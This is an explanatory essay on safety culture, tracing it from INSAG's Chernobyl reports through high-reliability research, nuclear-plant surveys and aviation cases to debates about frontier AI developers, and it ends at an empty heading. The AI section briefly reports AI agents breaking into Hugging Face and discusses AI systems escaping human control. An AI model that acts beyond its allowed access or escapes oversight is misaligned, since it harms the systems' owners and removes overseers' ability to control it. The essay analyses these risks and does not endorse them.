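# Safety culture: from nuclear and aviation safety to frontier AI developers

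## What safety culture means and how the idea arose after Chernobyl

Safety culture is the characteristics and attitudes of an organization and its workers that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with other goals such as output, cost or speed. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The idea has since spread from nuclear power to aviation, medicine, mining and oil, and researchers now ask whether it also fits frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A related body of research covers high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

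People practised safety culture before the term existed. *Whither Safety?* (2009), a chapter from a course on nuclear safety, gives the example of E. I. du Pont, who began making explosives in the early 1800s. He designed his powder mills so that a blast would go upwards or away from occupied buildings. He also built his own house inside the plant and made his managers live there too.

### The accident and the first report

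In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran an electrical test while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. They wanted to know whether a turbine generator that had lost its steam could power essential pumps as it slowed down, until the standby diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists had planned the test, and because people considered it purely electrical, it went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group.

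INSAG described that night in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The reactor stayed at half power for about nine hours at the request of the grid's controllers. When the operators resumed lowering the power, it collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat, against the 700 to 1,000 that the test plan required. They could raise it only to 200, and only by pulling most of the control rods (which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction) out of the core. They ran extra cooling pumps and switched off several automatic shutdown signals, known as trips, that might have interrupted the test. They continued even after a computer printout showed that the reserve of inserted rods was half the permitted minimum.

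At such low power, more steam in the cooling channels of this type of reactor sped up the reaction, which made more steam. At 1:23:04 the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, steam built up in the core, and power began to climb. The shift foreman ordered a shutdown at 1:23:40. By Soviet calculations, power reached 100 times its full level within four seconds and destroyed the reactor. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people from the surrounding zone.

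INSAG faulted the reactor's design, but the account it had to work from, which Soviet experts gave at a meeting in Vienna that August, was mostly a list of rules the operators had broken. Better equipment and more rules are only part of an answer if a crew can switch off the equipment and ignore the rules, so INSAG-1 located the root cause in the "human element". It called for training on simulators that could reproduce severe accidents, audits from inside and outside the utility to prevent complacency, and a constant awareness among all staff of what a departure from procedure might do. The group wrote that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", but it did not define the phrase. It had about a week to write the report and warned that it would be surprised if every detail turned out to be correct.

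### From a phrase to a definition

INSAG returned to the idea in the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), or INSAG-3, where it called the concept "crucial" and made it a fundamental principle of management. Here safety culture meant the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work bears on plant safety, together with a questioning attitude, the habit of asking before acting whether one understands the task and what could go wrong. Readers understandably wanted more, since nobody could have used INSAG-3 to find out whether a particular plant had a safety culture. According to the IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, an article in the agency's bulletin, INSAG received more than 56 sets of comments from 25 countries. Many were about safety culture, and the group took it up as a separate project.

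The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, contains the definition that most later writers start from. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, has used almost the same words on its *Safety culture* page, but broadened the definition to cover "protection and safety issues".

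INSAG said that it had composed the definition carefully. "Characteristics and attitudes" covers both structure (who reports to whom, what the company pays people for) and states of mind. "Organizations and individuals" means that neither management nor workers can treat safety as solely the other's problem. "Warranted by their significance" means that attention should be proportionate, since an organization that treats every minor fault, such as a loose handrail, as an emergency will have little attention left for the reactor.

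The phrase "overriding priority" is awkward because it builds a standard into the definition. Taken literally, it means that a plant that puts output first has no safety culture at all, rather than a bad one. INSAG was not consistent about this. It also wrote of an "effective" safety culture, which implies that there could be an ineffective one, and elsewhere asked only that safety override production "if necessary". A neutral definition, under which every organization has a safety culture, good or bad, is easier to use for comparing organizations.

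### How INSAG-4 argues

INSAG-4 argues that dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, so inspectors cannot observe them directly. But these attitudes lead to things inspectors can observe, such as records, budgets, promotions, and what people do when a procedure does not fit the situation. An assessor can therefore use the visible signs to test for the underlying attitudes. Everything practical in INSAG-4 depends on that inference, but it is also the weakest step in the argument, because an organization can produce many of the signs without the attitudes that are supposed to cause them.

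INSAG's third proposition is that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It says staff must carry out safety duties with alertness, full knowledge, sound judgement and a sense of accountability. The group also predicted that everyone in the industry would reply to its advice, "But this is what we do already".

INSAG then divided safety culture into two components. One is a framework, which policy-makers and managers have to create. Among its requirements are these:

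- Large organizations keep an independent internal unit that scrutinizes safety practices and reports to senior management, with a prominence matching that of the other main functions.
- Managers do not base rewards on output alone.
- Managers treat errors mainly as a source of experience and encourage people to report their own. They still discipline repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches staff to hide mistakes. (Safety specialists now call such a rule a just culture.)

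The reporting line matters because a safety unit that reported to the head of production would have to raise problems through the person whose targets those problems threatened.

The other component is how individuals respond to the framework. INSAG asked for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. For the questioning attitude, it listed eleven questions for workers to ask before starting a task, including "Do I understand the task?", "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go wrong?" A trained worker runs through these almost automatically for a routine job but needs to think deliberately about a novel one. The people who ran the Chernobyl test had classed it as harmless, although it was a novel job. A rigorous approach includes avoiding shortcuts and stopping to think when a problem arises. Communication includes documenting routine results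 as well as unusual ones.

An appendix turns all this into some 140 questions for governments, regulators, plant operators, researchers and designers. In paraphrase, a few of them are:

- Can anyone name a promotion that turned on the candidate's attitude to safety?
- How often do managers let production interfere with scheduled training?
- What would an operator do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake?
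- Do staff report errors even when no harm came of them?
- If a researcher finds that new results may invalidate an old safety analysis, and the first person to hear of it does nothing, where can the researcher go next?

INSAG offered these questions for self-examination and said they were not a checklist for Yes/No answers. Its stated reasons were that no list could be complete, that no long list could suit every organization, and that it wanted to provoke thought. The third proposition gives another reason, since ticking boxes is the kind of mechanical compliance the group was warning against. Many of the questions ask for examples or for what happened next, which makes them hard to answer with a reflexive yes. The IAEA has kept the same caution in its later Harmonised Safety Culture Model, which also lists a questioning attitude. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA launches tool for enhancing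 safety culture* that the agency intends to use the model in its assessment visits.

### The 1992 revision

By then two Soviet committees had re-examined the evidence. INSAG revised its own account of the accident in INSAG-7, which the IAEA published in 1992 as *The Chernobyl Accident*. Several well-known actions that had been called violations had not broken any rule.

| What the operators did | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
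|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Blocked the emergency cooling system | A violation | Permissible for the test with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; leaving it blocked through hours of half-power running outside the test plan was a violation and showed poor safety culture |
| Switched off the trip for loss of both turbines | A crucial violation; the trip would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required it at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
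| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation, in the face of a clear warning | Still a violation, but the operators probably did not know the figure at the critical time, or that it mattered for safety in the way it did |

Worse, the emergency shutdown system had a flaw. Each of the main control rods carried a length of graphite below its absorbing section, with water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly sped up the reaction in the lower core. The foreman's order to shut down may therefore have triggered the final power surge. INSAG thought this effect was probably decisive, but acknowledged that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

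Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised design changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw would matter could never occur. A Soviet official who worked on the reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International about a similar confidence, and attributed it to an eminent institution's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition".

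INSAG still faulted the operators, calling it reprehensible that they changed the test on the spot, without approval, when they could not reach the planned power. But it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, and it now found safety culture deficient "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations".

The revised account makes Chernobyl, in one respect, a better founding example of safety culture. The 1986 version was about people who broke rules, and stricter discipline would have been a natural response. In the 1992 version, designers knew of a dangerous fault and did not follow it up, the regulator was too weak to make them act, and operators did hazardous things that the rules allowed. That is much closer to what INSAG-4 is about. For example, no operating rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but operators with a questioning attitude would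 still have objected to it.

INSAG diagnosed a deficient safety culture in both 1986 and 1992, although a good part of its evidence had changed, so the diagnosis may be too easy to make. The group had no measure of safety culture in the Soviet industry from before the accident. It inferred the deficiency largely from what investigators found afterwards, when almost any omission looks like a symptom. Better control rods might also have prevented the explosion with the same people in the control room, though INSAG listed other weaknesses in the reactor that could have set off much the same accident. Chernobyl explains where the concept came from and what it is meant to identify, but a single case cannot show whether organizations with a better safety culture have fewer accidents.

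### Culture, climate and Schein's three layers

INSAG-4 did not settle how to get from the visible signs of a safety culture to what lies beneath them. The best-known account of these layers comes from Edgar Schein, an organizational scholar at MIT. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, Schein (2014) describes culture as what a group has learned over its history in solving its problems. The surface layer consists of practices and behavior that a visitor can see. The next consists of the values that members state when asked to justify what they do. The deepest consists of assumptions that members take so much for granted that they rarely put them into words, and these largely determine day-to-day behavior.

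Schein gives teamwork as an example. Most American organizations say they value it, yet they pay and promote people individually because of an unstated assumption that only individuals can really be held accountable. In one such company, groups went through exercises to reach consensus, but the decisions did not last because the effective managers made separate deals after the meeting.

Chernobyl can be read the same way, although INSAG did not use these terms. The stated rule required a minimum reserve of control rods. In practice, the staff let the reserve fall below that minimum for several hours on the day before the accident, and also during the test. The underlying assumption was that the minimum existed to keep power evenly spread across the core and had little to do with stopping the reactor.

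The layers also separate culture from climate. Safety climate is what staff say about safety at their workplace at one point in time, usually in a questionnaire. Schein placed climate at the surface and argued that most surveys claiming to measure culture cover only parts of it, typically how employees feel about the organization. Such surveys are useful, but they will miss assumptions that nobody thinks to question. To uncover those, he recommended group interviews. He described a colleague who asks workers what the important safety rules are, whether it is ever acceptable to break one, and if so, why, with the last answer being the most revealing. In New York, for example, utility workers took off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see their work.

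Schein was much more skeptical than INSAG about general lists of good traits. He argued that an organization contains at least three subcultures. Executives attend mostly to finances, engineers try to design human error out of the system, and operators cope with the surprises that remain. Each has its own assumptions about safety, so the organization as a whole probably doesn't have a single set. He concluded that there is no ideal safety culture, and warned that a program that works in the nuclear industry might not work in an airline, because the risks and the workers differ.

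## What accident studies, fieldwork and surveys show in nuclear power and aviation

To find out whether a better safety culture prevents accidents, researchers need to study organizations that have not failed, or compare many organizations with different safety records.

### Fieldwork on organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could have failed disastrously but had not. Roberts lists the original sites in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The team relied on long observation because they had little earlier research to build on and did not yet know what to ask in a questionnaire.

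*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described aircraft carrier crews who were young and largely inexperienced, almost all of whom left within about forty months. They launched and caught jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Redundancy helps explain how they did this safely. For each landing, crews set four braking engines to suit the plane's weight and speed, and a wrong setting could pull off the tailhook or let the plane roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened in on the settings. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, with no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

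Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from such work. The carrier study has an example of each:

- *Preoccupation with failure* means treating small errors as warnings. The Navy's written flight rules are largely a record of past mistakes, and they forbid actions that turned out badly before.
- *Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting easy explanations. New officers keep arriving with fresh ideas and veteran petty officers argue back, so even standard procedures get repeated scrutiny.
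- *Sensitivity to operations* means knowing what is happening right now. During landings, experienced crew members monitor constant chatter on several channels and react at once to anything out of the ordinary.
- *Commitment to resilience* means preparing to recover from failures that nobody prevented. Most officers know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
- *Deference to expertise* means that decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and superiors do not punish a false alarm.

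Hospitals have since copied these practices. The fieldwork shows how the practices operate, but it is much weaker evidence that they cause the good record. Roberts acknowledges that most of this research studies organizations chosen because researchers already thought they were reliable. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether less reliable organizations do the same things. Even the Enterprise ran aground on a reef off San Diego in 1985, and Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise may have been partly to blame. Their study comes closest to a comparison with a carrier that lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts. Its crew had to finish training during a difficult ocean exercise, and the observers thought the risks were visibly higher.

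Roberts also points out that the team studied parts of larger organizations. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. A company's best-run unit is therefore poor evidence about the rest of it. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and actual practice even in air traffic control, one of the original sites.

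### Normal accidents and the nuclear near misses

The Berkeley group was partly answering Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later produce a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for people to recover from a fault. Perrow thought these two properties required contradictory kinds of management, because people on the spot need to use their own judgement to handle complexity, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

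The carriers partly answer that dilemma. Roberts describes organizations that make decisions through the hierarchy in routine periods and leave them to the people with expertise when the pace picks up. So an organization can apparently use both approaches, though at different times.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion or war had seemed to favor the optimists. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. Bombers flew there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell an attack from a broken communication link. If the plane had hit the radar and the conventional explosives in its bombs had gone off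 there, the result might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The Air Force had added the flights as a safety backup, but they created a new way for a disaster to happen. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to play down their errors, which limited what anyone learned from them.

La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed these organizations were immune to accidents. They had asked how some organizations do so much better than expected. This defence is reasonable and makes the two positions largely compatible, since good practices could cut the accident rate tenfold without eliminating accidents. It also means the fieldwork gives no assurance where a single accident would be intolerable.

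Both theories are hard to refute. One predicts an accident "sooner or later", which sets no deadline, and the other lets researchers withdraw the label of high reliability after an accident. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) described a culture that went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If a culture can change that fast, a month-old assessment is of little use. The change also can't explain the collision if the collision is the main evidence for it.

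### The survey of American nuclear plants

A survey can cover both strong and weak plants, which the fieldwork did not. The most thorough survey appears in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). Two of the three researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owns the survey data.

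In the summer of 2010, the survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 percent responded. The 2,876 usable responses came from 63 sites, 97 percent of the sites operating in the country. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Morrow and colleagues kept 60 of the original 110 statements and grouped them into nine factors, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, questioning attitude and training quality. The average score was 5.61. People rated their own sense of responsibility highest, at 6.54, and management's commitment lowest, at 5.07.

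Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average with eleven measures of performance, in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means sites with higher survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Performance measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
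| Allegations to the NRC from site personnel | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses the NRC thought the site was not tackling | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
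| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Almost every correlation has the expected sign, and 13 of the 22 are significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is therefore very probably real, but it is modest. In the significant results, the two measures share roughly 7 to 20 percent of their variation, calculated by squaring the correlation. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 63 sites. For an estimated correlation of −0.37, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.57 and −0.13.

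Morrow and colleagues concluded that survey scores tracked same-year performance more strongly and consistently than performance a year later. The overall score does not clearly show this difference. It correlated significantly with six performance measures in the same year and seven in the following year, and the average correlations were nearly equal (−0.26 and −0.27). Correlations for individual factors were less stable. For example, the correlation between training quality and emergency shutdowns was −0.46 in 2010 and −0.09 in 2011.

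The conclusion is better supported when all nine factors go into one statistical model. Together they accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. But with only 63 sites, nine random scores would account for about 15 percent by chance, and the standard correction for this lowers the range to between 10 and 43 percent. For 2011, the corrected figure is 39 percent for allegations and 15 percent or less for every other measure.

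Allegations are also the least independent of the measures. Staff who lack confidence in their managers will probably give low survey scores and take their complaints to the regulator, so the survey and the allegations may partly measure the same distrust. Inspection findings have a similar problem, because the NRC designed those categories to pick up signs of a weak culture. Emergency shutdowns, water chemistry and lost output are better tests, and the survey had some success predicting all three. But reactor accidents are so rare that no survey of 63 sites could test whether it predicts them, and the link between fewer shutdowns and fewer meltdowns remains an assumption.

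Studies in other industries have found effects of similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, published between 2006 and 2010, in which a better safety climate was associated with fewer accidents or injuries, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.39 in size. Most of those outcomes were personal injuries, the only measure that was unrelated to the nuclear survey in both years.

### Which causes which

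Culture and performance might be correlated because good performance improves how staff rate the culture. Workers at a plant that has just had two emergency shutdowns will probably rate its management lower. Morrow and colleagues could not rule this out, because the 2010 performance figures covered the whole year, including months before the survey. Comparing survey scores with the following year's performance helps only a little, because a plant that does badly in one year tends to do badly in the next.

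A better test controls for the earlier year's performance. Joe and Blackwood (2006), working at Idaho National Laboratory, did this in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, using data from 64 sites for 2001 to 2004. They used allegations to the NRC as a sign of whether staff felt free to raise concerns at work, and compared them with the number of human performance problems in the NRC's records. Allegations predicted the next year's problems in all three pairs of years, even after controlling for existing problems. Problems also predicted the next year's allegations most of the time, after controlling for earlier allegations.

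So the influence may well run both ways, and errors at a plant could damage trust, which in turn could lead to more errors. There are also more ordinary explanations. An allegation may bring inspectors, who then record problems that already existed. A third factor, such as incompetent management or worn-out equipment, could cause both.

The meta-analyses also leave open whether safety climate affects accidents. In Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis, the correlation was stronger in studies that measured climate before the accidents (0.35) than in studies that measured it afterwards (0.22), which supports the idea that it does. But Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries.

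The most convincing evidence would come from improving the culture at some sites and seeing whether they became safer than the others, but hardly anyone has done this. *A Literature Review of Safety Culture* (Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner, 2013) called the link between culture and performance "tenuous at best", partly because few studies had tested it and most of those did not measure the effect of trying to improve the culture. The survey by Morrow and colleagues, published a year later, strengthened the case for a correlation but did not test an intervention. Improving a culture is also difficult. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011) found no simple way to do it and noted that attempts frequently fail.

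One apparent success is the McGuire nuclear station, which Duke Power began to reform in 1994 with a program much like the one INSAG advised. *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art* (Sorensen, 2002) reports that refueling shutdowns fell from about 90 days to 33 and the station's output rose from about 72 to 89 percent of capacity. Sorensen notes that these figures measure efficiency, and that whether efficient plants are also safer still needs proper study.

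### Inferring the culture from the accident

Accident investigations offer far more detail than surveys. Sorensen describes a study in which Idaho researchers analyzed 35 significant events at nuclear plants. Latent errors, which do no harm until something else goes wrong, outnumbered immediate ones by four to one. The latent errors included known problems that nobody had corrected and poor testing after maintenance. Safety culture could plausibly help prevent accidents, because people with a questioning attitude should catch such errors.

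An explanation is circular when an investigator infers a bad culture from an accident, as INSAG largely did with Chernobyl, and then uses that culture to explain the accident. Hindsight makes this worse. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how investigators tend to dwell on what an operator did wrong rather than on what would have seemed sensible at the time.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten nearly six inches into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames a poor safety culture. Yet he also says that the NRC had thought of Davis-Besse as perhaps the safest plant in the region. If the regulator could recognize the bad culture only after seeing the hole, the concept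 had no predictive value there. But Lochbaum also cites evidence that an inspector could have found before the discovery. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner, and staff had raised problems that nobody fixed.

Blaming an event on poor safety culture is circular if the event is the only evidence of that culture. Evidence from before the event only partly solves this problem, because an investigator also needs to know how often plants with a clean record make the same kinds of decisions. The investigator also needs limits on what counts as a culture problem. Lochbaum says that several plants had further safety problems after the NRC intervened in their cultures, but he attributes these to causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures instead of culture. Many investigators would have called poor maintenance a symptom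 of the culture if they had found it before the intervention.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

Airlines and aviation regulators have built the most developed system for finding such evidence early. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had understood "cleared for the approach" to mean they could descend immediately. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its rules to require pilots to stay at their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the approach route.

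Confidential reporting is meant to let regulators learn of a hazard from one crew's mistake and fix it before another crew crashes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. NASA has no power to punish anyone. Its analysts read each report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove anything that would identify the people involved. If they see a hazard, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA or another body that can fix it, and that body decides whether to make a change.

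The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend a license over a violation that the pilot reported within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. This policy is an example of "just culture", and it brings the FAA information that pilots might otherwise withhold. Many airlines run similar programs, in which representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA review reports together.

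Reporting systems help reveal hazards but measure them poorly, because reports are voluntary and an increase could mean either more mistakes or more trust. Commercial flying has become very safe over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and nobody has cleanly separated the contribution of reporting from theirs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had given the plane larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development but left it out of the pilots' manual. The company also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the new model. In both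 crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Dobbe cites a principle of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". MCAS is a good example, because the software did what its designers had specified, but the design was dangerous.

Reporting also failed. The Indonesian plane had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. But their entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms, and the plane flew again the next morning. In mid-2018, a senior manager at the Boeing factory had warned that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering quality and urged the company to pause production, but Boeing kept production going.

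Much of the commentary on Boeing's culture was written after the crashes and can be criticized as circular. Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf is better evidence, because it came two years before the first crash. According to a congressional investigation, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Without figures from other manufacturers, however, it is hard to know how unusual Boeing was. The case also supports Schein's point about subcultures, since pilots had a well-established way to report mistakes, but that did not protect engineers who objected to a design or a schedule.

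In December 2020 Congress responded with a law that, among other things, required the FAA's safety office to assess its own culture every year. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2024) reviewed the first assessments. Only 30 percent of staff answered the 2022 survey, a general questionnaire with a few safety questions added. The 2023 survey focused on safety, and 37 percent answered, compared with 70 percent or more in the NRC's surveys of its own staff. FAA officials took the results to show that employees felt free to speak up, and saw more need for improvement in sharing lessons and in the visibility of senior leaders. The finding that employees felt free to speak up deserves some caution, because people who distrust their managers may be the least likely to respond.

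The National Academies committee regarded a survey as only a first step, to be followed by conversations between managers and staff. It had seen no evidence that the most senior managers were engaged in those conversations. It also thought yearly surveys were too frequent, since the culture of a large organization changes slowly. The FAA decided that fully assessing each airline's culture would take too many resources for routine oversight, and instead gave its inspectors prompts for recording worrying behavior. The committee doubted that the agency had the expertise to judge an airline's culture, and suggested that examining the airline's formal system for managing safety might be more practical.

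## The case for safety culture at AI developers, and the objections

Some researchers and former employees argue that AI developers should build the kind of safety culture that nuclear plants and airlines try to maintain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI models could cause very serious harm, by accident as well as through deliberate misuse.
2. Nobody can write rules for every hazard in advance, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.
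3. Developers make most of the decisions that affect safety, such as what to test, how to read an ambiguous result and whether to delay a launch. Outsiders often learn of these decisions later, if at all.
4. Where the rules run out, the decisions depend on what staff notice, what they are willing to say and what their managers reward.
5. Other industries have learned how to shape such habits, and AI developers could do the same.

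Advocates argue that AI developers can make a serious accident less likely by deliberately building a safety culture. Most of the dispute is about whether other industries' methods would work at an AI company and whether good habits could withstand commercial pressure.

### From research papers to a resignation

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave an early version of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They treated "organizational risks" as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. A developer might leak a dangerous model by accident, have it stolen, or suppress its employees' concerns. They suggested internal and external audits, several layers of defense and strong information security. These are mostly structures that managers set up, like the framework recommended in INSAG-4.

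David Manheim's paper *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) focused more on the obstacles. AI researchers did not agree on which risks mattered most, and they had few standard safety practices for a safety culture to reinforce.

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Leike said little about what a better culture would look like day to day.

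### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

David Robinson tried to answer that in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it responds to them, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

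Robinson's main target was iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards as they appear. The rationale is sensible, since millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss, and a developer can fix them before it builds anything more dangerous. Robinson objected that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also argued that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. His main example was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

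But aviation learned by trial and error too. The FAA tightened its rule on approaches only after 92 people died in a crash near Dulles. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood". To show that AI developers cannot learn the same way, Robinson must also argue that one AI failure could be too large to recover from.

According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If that risk is real, Robinson argued, developers have to get things nearly right the first time, because they may not get a second try. The case for giving up iterative deployment therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst plausible failure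 is. Someone who expects AI accidents to be like plane crashes, which are terrible but leave everyone else able to learn from them, has much less reason to give it up.

Robinson would borrow layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning from nuclear power and aviation, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He would also bring in people from those fields. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026). In the essay, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, he recalled no co-worker at OpenAI with a background in aircraft safety or preventing reactor meltdowns. This claim is unusually concrete for a complaint about culture, and OpenAI could easily refute it if it were wrong.

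The advice on redundancy needs more care than Robinson takes in the quoted remarks, because a backup can create new dangers, as the bomber flights over Thule did. An extra AI system that monitors other AI systems could likewise add its own faults or make staff less watchful.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He listed tighter security in research and testing, training models to do tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and better real-time monitoring. These measures are relevant to the failures Robinson described, but most are technical, and the statement did not address his complaints about the pace of work or the lack of people from other hazardous industries.

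Robinson is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Bot Mutiny reports that he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, and skeptical readers on the forum Hacker News suspected that he could speak freely only because he had already made his money. These might be reasons to discount his description of life at OpenAI, but they don't affect whether trial and error suits a technology that could fail irreversibly. He also did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hardworking. He complained that they were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, a problem that good intentions would not fix.

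### Hazards that nobody understands well

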